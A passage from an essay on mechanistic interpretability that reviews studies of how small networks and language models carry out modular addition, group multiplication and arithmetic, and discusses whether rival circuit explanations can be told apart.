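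The ability looked sudden only because memorised answers had been interfering with an algorithm that grew gradually. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, probably drove the shift from memorisation to the rotation algorithm. It favours the algorithm because the algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation needs. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. When they had enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay.

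Barez and colleagues point out that the measures are limited because researchers must know the finished mechanism to derive them, and can only then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

The three phases are not fixed either. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network without attention on addition modulo 23, and divided its training into one phase of memorisation and two of generalisation. During memorisation, the network first learned the pairs that appeared in its training data in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero, and it learned those afterwards.

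Beckmann and Queloz see this kind of change as the start of "principled understanding", in which a model stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them. The progress measures support this description of the change, but whether the result counts as understanding depends on their theory of understanding, which measurements of loss cannot test.

### The clock and the pizza

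Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Clock and the Pizza* whether other networks would learn the same method. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock" and trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. Step 2 of the clock requires multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's, and fixing the attention removed the network's most convenient way to do this.

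These networks still learned to add, apparently by a method that Zhong and colleagues called the "pizza", which uses the midpoint of a straight line between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The midpoint between 12 and 4 also lies towards 2, but nearer the centre, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a twelve-hour clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

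The method has a characteristic weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, and so are 2 and 8. Both halfway points fall on the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the formula for the pizza's scores, this shows up as an extra factor:

|cos(π*k*(*a*−*b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*)

Here *p* is the number at which counting restarts. With *p* = 113 and *k* = 1, the extra factor is about 0.96 for 60 + 70 but only 0.014 for 60 + 3, because 60 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. A pizza network with only that circle would have great trouble with 60 + 3, although people find it easier than 60 + 70.

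Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by leaving a network with only one of its circles. Accuracy in the fixed-attention network dropped to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A network with ordinary attention, which they took to be a clock, did not have this weakness and scored 100% with three circles.

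Once the researchers had isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75%. An algorithm the network was not using could therefore still match three-quarters of the variation, because both algorithms favour the right answer. Both formulas also contain cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so a pizza network would probably have passed the original study's test of keeping only the key frequencies. That test confirms the last steps of the clock more firmly than the multiplication in the middle, for which Nanda and colleagues had to rely on their analysis of attention heads and neurons.

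The two algorithms also do not cover everything Zhong and colleagues found. Only about 34% of their successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper networks. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add.

### How the neurons do their part

Both studies left the layer of neurons as a black box. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, observe that Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had checked what the layer does by running it on every possible pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues don't consider such a check an explanation, because it only gives a table of the layer's inputs and outputs.

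They supplied the missing step for pizza networks. The direction of the halfway point gives half the combined angle, *w*(*a*+*b*)/2, but the answer requires the full angle, so the neurons have to double the half-angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and passes on a signal set to twice that angle. Adding up these signals approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. The exact area is proportional to cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), the score the network needs.

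Yip and colleagues used this account to prove a limit on the layer's error from its weights, without running it on every pair. The proof is compact and covers one part of the network. It also shows that the account contains information the table lacked, because the table gives no way to avoid checking every pair. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

### Are the clock and the pizza the same algorithm?

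McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use the same strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

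Neither 59 nor 113 can be split in this way, since both are prime. But each circle in a network still narrows the answer to a group of neighbouring candidates. For 60 + 70, the circle with *k* = 1 gives high scores to numbers near the right answer, 17, such as 16, and the circle with *k* = 50 gives high scores to a different set that includes 78 and 8. Only the right answer gets the maximum score on every circle. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number at which counting restarts, and found that pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

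They present the strategy as a template that networks can carry out in different ways, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures. At that level, the clock and the pizza can be one algorithm even if their intermediate steps differ. The template explains why a handful of circles is enough, but predicting that a network will do poorly on numbers opposite each other on a circle also requires the details of the pizza.

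Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the bolder claim that the details also match. They examined hundreds of trained networks and the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both published networks, the signals entering the neurons at a given frequency formed a filled disc, as they should if the network adds the two points and works inside the circle. A true clock would produce only the rim. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

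This is good evidence against a sharp division at that stage of the computation, but the two networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues rated the networks on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the output scores do not depend on how far apart the two inputs are. The supposed clock was rated 0.85 and the pizza 0.17. Networks can begin the same way and still differ in how well later steps correct the pizza's weakness.

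Researchers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, lists the clock and the pizza as alternative algorithms and then mentions the unified account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes Nanda and colleagues' network as a clock. The circles, the few frequencies and the final scoring have held up best from the original account, while researchers dispute the multiplication in the middle.

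### Which questions the algorithm answers

The sentence "the model adds because it contains an addition circuit" failed as an explanation because it left out the algorithm. For modular addition, researchers have supplied the algorithm, and none of its steps is itself modular addition. The steps multiply coordinates, add the products and compare the results with each candidate. Anyone who knows the trigonometric identities can work out from those steps that 17 will score highest for 60 + 70, and that the method will work for pairs the network never saw in training. The ability therefore follows from the description, as the doubter demanded.

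The algorithm also explains particular errors. If researchers left the main network with only *k* = 14, the wrong answers scoring closest to 17 would be 9 and 25, its neighbors on that circle. The blind spots that Zhong and colleagues found are errors of this kind, and researchers could not have predicted them from knowing only that a circuit is "needed for addition".

He and colleagues derived a similar prediction for their networks without attention. Each neuron in such a network contributes a noisy signal for the answer, and most of the noise cancels out when the signals are added. In an idealised version, two false peaks remain, at twice each input. For 60 + 70 modulo 113, these would be at 7 and 27, half as high as the correct peak at 17. Their account also implies that the function each neuron applies to its input matters only through the part that treats positive and negative inputs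 alike. When they replaced that function in a trained network, accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring, which treats them alike, but fell to 3.6% with cubing, about what guessing among 23 answers would give.

Other questions remain open even for this small task. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number of frequencies falls so sharply when a network has an extra layer or learns its own coordinates for the numbers. They also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs. The algorithm does not explain why training arrives at it, although He and colleagues have a theory of how the starting weights determine which frequencies the trained network uses.

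The ability is unusually narrow. Competence covers an open-ended range of cases, but this network has symbols for only 113 numbers, so it can be given only 12,769 different sums. Researchers could check every sum, and they knew the correct rule before they began. Nanda and colleagues say that even this analysis took a great deal of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits on much harder tasks.

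## Is the structure found in the network or supplied by the researcher?

Researchers who studied modular addition disagreed mainly about one step in the middle of the algorithm. On a closely related task, two teams trained the same kind of network and described different algorithms, each supported by experiments. If rival accounts can pass the usual tests, then an account that passes them may come more from the researcher than from the network. That would be the best technical reason to say that interpretability only redescribes what a model can do.

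### Two accounts of the same network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five books on a shelf. Making one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and every rearrangement has one that undoes it. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these properties a group. The order of the rearrangements usually matters. For example, swapping the first two books and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

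The networks received symbols for two rearrangements and had to pick the single rearrangement with the same effect. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, and Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm to cover all groups. Their version uses matrices, which are grids of numbers. A 5 × 5 grid can describe a rearrangement by having a 1 in each row and column to show where each book goes. Multiplying the grids for two rearrangements gives the grid for their combined effect. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

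1. The network looks up the matrices for the two rearrangements.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

Undoing the right answer puts every book back in its original place, so all five diagonal entries are 1 and the total is 5. Undoing a wrong answer leaves at least two books out of place, so the total is at most 3. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations, and the same steps give the cosine scores found in the earlier network.

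The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in most detail seemed to use a more compact set of 4 × 4 matrices, along with a number that recorded whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Scores calculated from the matrices and this number accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only that part of the output, the loss on test pairs fell by 70%. The network's table of input symbols could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, one for each of the 16 matrix entries and one for the odd-or-even number. The researchers also reported that they could extract the product matrix from the neurons' activations.

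Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons responded the same way to every rearrangement in certain sets, called cosets. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the book in place 5 to place 1.

A neuron can use these sets to rule out answers. Suppose it tracks whether the book in place 5 ends up in place 1. The rearrangement made first takes that book to some place, and the one made second brings a book from some place to place 1. The tracked book ends up in place 1 only if the two places are the same. In an example that Stander and colleagues give, the neuron receives one number for each rearrangement:

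| Place | Number if the first rearrangement takes the book there | Number if the second brings a book from there to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

When the places match, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the first rearrangement takes the book to place 4 and the second brings a book from place 2, the sum is 4, and the neuron's activity rules out every answer that puts the tracked book in place 1. If the places are 1 and 2, the sum is −2, which the neuron turns into zero even though the book has not reached place 1. Another neuron with the signs reversed covers that case. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place together identify every rearrangement.

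This procedure produces much the same scores without multiplying matrices. Adding up the diagonal in Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm counts the books that the candidate sends to the right place, and counting the simple cosets that the candidate shares with the right answer gives the same number. So we can't tell which procedure the network uses from a close match to its output scores. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. They looked for stored matrices and matrix multiplication and found neither, except for the odd-or-even number.

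The researchers also reversed the sign of the signals from one input, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing the signals from both inputs left it at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether the signals cancel. The neurons' fixed function normally turns negative sums into zero, which loses the difference between "the signals cancel" and "the sum is negative". When the researchers changed it to make negative sums positive instead, the networks' already tiny loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains this improvement, which nothing in the matrix account predicts.

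### A third account and a harder test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the weights, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the neurons' part in the multiplication. The coset account requires a neuron's two signals to cancel when the answer belongs to a certain coset, but many sets of numbers would meet that requirement, including some that would be useless because the signals would also nearly cancel for many other answers.

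The missing detail was that the 4 × 4 matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, just as the rearrangements shuffle five books. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 (5 × 5) neurons. This solved a puzzle from the original study, where networks learned another set of 4 × 4 matrices much less often, even though it would serve the matrix algorithm equally well. The smallest set of vectors those matrices shuffle has ten members, so a circuit built on it needs at least 100 neurons.

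Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs. They turned each account into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The program assumes the worst case wherever the account leaves something open. They trained 100 new networks, and the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every one of them. Their own account gave an average bound of 50.4%, and a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair of inputs. They claim to understand only about half the networks. In many of the others, they found specific ways the weights departed from their account.

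A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because researchers have to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. They did more damage to the account by repeating the coset team's interventions on a network that the account could not fit and getting results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the coset team's results were only weak evidence for it.

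Much of the structure in this dispute is in the networks themselves. Anyone who measures the weights will find both the cosets and the small set of matrices. A neuron's response to one of its inputs fits the third account if and only if it has both properties. The first two teams claimed more than their evidence supported when they described how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

### Counting the explanations that pass

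In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations the usual tests would accept. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Many researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that did the task perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

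Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The team tried this with two algorithms for XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if it finds either. They tested each algorithm with activation patching, which swaps intermediate values between runs on different inputs. At several locations in the network, both algorithms correctly predicted the effect of every swap, with 159 perfect matches in all.

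As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the count, at least up to four tasks. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

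These totals probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, and some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that does almost nothing. The conflict between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation. (The philosopher W. V. Quine had a similar worry about grammars, since different sets of rules can generate the same sentences.) Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but they want anyone who thinks so to show why.

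### When any algorithm will fit

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. The standard test for this is to swap intermediate values.

A language model should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with its value from another sentence, in which the giver was named first, the algorithm answers "Kristi". If the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the language model, making the matching change to the model's activations should also produce "Kristi". Researchers repeat this for many pairs of sentences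 and report how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

The variable may not correspond to any single neuron, so researchers train a mapping to find it. The mapping converts the activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates, and the mapping is reversed to turn the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear mappings, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

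Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as a few conditions hold. Passing the test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer's activations can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. These conditions can fail, but Sutter and colleagues consider them reasonable for real models.

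Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table. If the activations identify the input exactly, the mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network was doing before. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model matches its training data without capturing a pattern that holds elsewhere.

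The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the researchers found the same problem in networks that can't. They tested the algorithm for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi on Pythia, a family of language models. The two larger models they tested had learned the task and the two smaller ones had not. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The researchers also found close matches in the two smaller models after training. Since neither the untrained models nor the smaller trained ones could do the task, the algorithm can't have explained an ability to do it.

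### Controls on networks that can't do the task

Untrained networks make a useful control. Researchers can apply the same method, with the same settings and data, to a network that has the same design but random weights. If the trained network scores no better than the random one, the result is no evidence that training produced the structure, however convincing the structure looks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which extract candidate features from activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they report that automated scores for how interpretable the features were did not separate transformers with random weights from trained ones. A high score therefore isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

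The features found in a random network may be real. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if its arithmetic is exact, a transformer with random weights will almost certainly produce different activations for different inputs. Its activations therefore retain information about the words in a sentence, and an autoencoder could detect some of it. But a random transformer can't complete the sentence about Juana and Kristi, so these features don't explain how a trained one does.

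In the Pythia experiments, the largest model tested began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its success can't show what the model learned. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose along with the model's performance. This is the pattern to expect if training builds the variable the researchers were looking for.

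Another control is to test the mapping on cases unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and its accuracy was low. If the mapping had captured the giver's position in the sentence, it should have worked for any names, so it had probably memorised facts about particular names.

A poor match can also mislead. In a task about comparing inputs, the team tested an algorithm that copies one input and works out everything else in a single later step. It still scored near 50% with their non-linear mapping. Further experiments suggested that the network did contain the copied input and that the mapping was too small to extract it. Before rejecting an algorithm, researchers need to know that their method would have found it if it were there.

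### Four replies

The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings. The theorem then no longer applies, and the Pythia results suggest that linear mappings respond to what a model has learned. But some networks seem to encode some information non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss it. Allowing more flexible mappings risks fitting an algorithm that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results, but say they can't formally justify this. Linear mappings sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so they too may supply part of the ability. Researchers who used probes argued for years over how complex a probe should be, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it.

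Another reply is that many of the rival explanations are the same one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to build a test that compares two networks without first describing how either works. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its parent than to those of the other network. If neither network is consistently closer, the score is near 1 and the two probably share an interpretation.

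They tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew because they had written them by hand. Each network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the test also detected similarities between different algorithms of the same type. It also separated Pythia models from GPT-2 models on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in each.

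The test on hand-written algorithms is good evidence that equivalence can be measured, but the approach solves only part of the problem. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on other researchers' circuits to decide which parts they could safely change. Their definition of equivalence also depends on which mappings researchers allow. If researchers allow every mapping, almost any network can count as implementing almost any algorithm, and the comparison becomes meaningless. The definition also doesn't necessarily treat the two XOR algorithms as equivalent. One network fitted both, but they are equivalent only if every network that fits one also fits the other.

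Researchers could instead demand identifiability, meaning that their criteria should allow only one explanation for a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would achieve this, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. They think it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Another option is to judge explanations by several criteria at once. The dispute over group multiplication supports stricter demands, because Wu and colleagues found gaps in their own account when they tried to use it to prove the network's accuracy. Even so, a unique explanation may require assumptions that real networks don't satisfy.

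The last reply is to accept several explanations. Physicists can describe a moving body with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model can likewise use whichever account works, and Méloux and colleagues consider this legitimate if researchers state their purpose. Accounts at different levels of detail need not conflict, but the two XOR algorithms do, because they are equally detailed answers to the same question. An engineer could use either one to predict the network's output, but would still not know which one the network uses.

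## Do language models work by one rule or by many partial ones?

The disputes over group multiplication and XOR were about which algorithm a network used. But a large language model may not use any single algorithm to add. Training could leave it with many partial methods, none reliable alone. Explaining the model's ability to add would then mean describing these methods, how they combine, and why the combination is so often right.

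### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced individual computations through Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight model at the time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method in a variety of contexts. For the sum 36 + 59, Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic's researchers found three mechanisms at work simultaneously:

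- One estimates the size of the sum and puts it at about 92.
- One works out that the sum ends in 5.
- One works out that the sum ends in 95.

The model adds up the effects of all three on its output, and 95 is the answer that fits them best. The first two would be enough for this sum, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate could be off by almost 5 and still give the right answer.

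This is a real analysis of the ability by Cummins's standard, since estimating a sum and finding its last digit are both simpler than adding. But it is incomplete, because getting a final 5 from 6 and 9 is itself a small addition, and a complete explanation must include how the model does that too.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism of arithmetic in four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare problems such as "226 − 68 =" across all four basic operations, and traced the circuit on problems the model got right. Their most detailed results come from Llama3-8B.

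Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When the activations of everything outside this circuit were replaced with averages, the circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the problems right.

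Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded, for example, to an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues call these neurons heuristics and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics", because the neurons' effects add up in no particular order.

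Suppose a language model is given 226 − 68, and one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers from 145 to 165. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of those only 158 is between 145 and 165. Together the neurons pick out the right answer, although none of them does the subtraction.

The researchers sorted neurons into heuristic types by comparing the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems that a given heuristic should cover. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. Then they tested the labels by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the problems that type should help with, and by less on other problems. Some accuracy survived because each problem relies on several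 types of heuristic.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Heuristics already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest stage when it was good at arithmetic, and the final set of heuristics developed gradually. The researchers found no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier method, or that a better method was replacing them, as one had replaced memorised answers in modular addition.

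The researchers defined the categories by looking at patterns of activity and picking out those they recognised. They acknowledge that this could impose human concepts on the model. The experiments with switched-off neurons reduce the worry, because a label that reflected only the researchers' own concepts would not predict which problems the model does worse on.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a more unified account of addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the same models, and in Llama3.1-8B. They tested the models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

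They found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles and along a line. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, or corkscrew, so they call the whole pattern a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding two numbers means adding their turns around each circle, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circles work like this:

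| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

The line records overall size and so separates 95 from 195.

To check that the helix is what GPT-J uses, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the values their formula gives for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's real activations. A formula with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in random order, had no such effect. The helix therefore avoids the problem with unrestricted mappings in causal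 abstraction, which are flexible enough to fit anything.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices representing the two numbers to the end of the addition problem. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the model's neurons are enough to get 80% of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

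Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that neurons use to build the sum's helix from the other two, but they suspect that the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as the clock. Researchers disputed this same step in modular addition, so the work on language models provides no independent support for the clock explanation of it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model might use circles instead of adding lengths along a line because circles tolerate errors better. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations, and it accounted for 99.7% of the variation. But adding along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to about 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. This result is preliminary, but it would explain why rough size alone isn't enough for accurate addition.

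### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one point on the circle of 10 is, in the other paper's terms, a heuristic for sums with a particular last digit. Claude's three mechanisms also fit both descriptions. Two of them match the circles of 10 and 100, and the third, the estimate, serves the same function as the line.

The two studies also rest mainly on different models. Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found their best evidence in GPT-J. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, a later version of Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified algorithms, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like number features as part of a larger mechanism.

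Researchers still disagree about how independent the heuristics are. The evidence suggests that later neurons in GPT-J use one shared representation of the sum, but it doesn't settle the question for the Llama models. If neurons do share a representation, changing it should change what all of them contribute, whereas most should be unaffected if each one instead responds to its own pattern in the original numbers.

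None of this settles how the strongest models of 2026 add. GPT-J gets nearly a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and both studies used models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B reads one digit at a time, so it must have another mechanism to combine the digits.

### A board, or a set of local rules?

A similar dispute concerns Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data did not include the board or the rules. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

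At its best, Othello-GPT chose a legal move 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained a version without the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on a test that included those games. Yetman argues from this result that the model can't be using a look-up table of memorised sequences.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly, but non-linear ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work almost perfectly if they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" rather than "black" from "white". When either team changed the model's record of a square, its moves became legal for the altered board, so Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

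The case for local rules comes from Lin and colleagues (2024). As Beckmann and Queloz describe their findings, one rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model detect specific patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has gone and favour moves common at that stage, such as moves to the edge late in the game.

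Both sides can be right, because one describes what the model keeps track of and the other describes how. Many local rules could maintain a single accurate board. But the local rules are evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned the game's rule in its general form, which is the same for every square and direction. A model with a separate rule for moves to A4 has learned some consequences of the general rule one at a time.

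Othello-GPT also doesn't always rely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, it often computes its move before it has computed the state of the board. According to Yetman, this is because almost every empty square is legal by then, so the model no longer needs the positions of the discs. Its board representation therefore explains its moves better in the middle of the game than at the end.

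### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict accurately without using the rule a scientist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer that predicts the paths of planets. Newton's law of gravity explains those paths by a force between two bodies that falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance between them doubles. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the network as about the size of GPT-2, with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens.

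Vafa and colleagues developed an "inductive bias probe" rather than looking for a circuit. The probe gives a trained model a small amount of information about a new task to test how it extrapolates. If the network had learned to predict orbits using Newton's law, it should extrapolate to the forces the law implies. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's force predictions. The formula they recovered made no physical sense, although the network predicted the orbits very accurately.

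This is good evidence against the claim that the network predicts orbits because it has learned Newton's law, but it isn't evidence that the network uses a bag of heuristics. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. A network could also predict orbits by fitting curves, which would be a single general method that doesn't involve forces. Vafa and colleagues ask what the network is biased toward, if not a known law. *From Kepler to Newton* describes the reason for the failure as still unclear and investigates it.

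The probe has practical value because models that did better on it also did better when researchers trained them further on new tasks that depend on the same underlying laws. A model that predicts orbits well may still do poorly on those tasks.

### Can heuristics explain reliable performance?

Yetman asks when good performance shows that a system represents the thing it deals with. In his example, Maha has to collect her children from school and sets off from somewhere new. She might use a map or always turn right, which happens to lead to the school, so her arrival doesn't show which she did.

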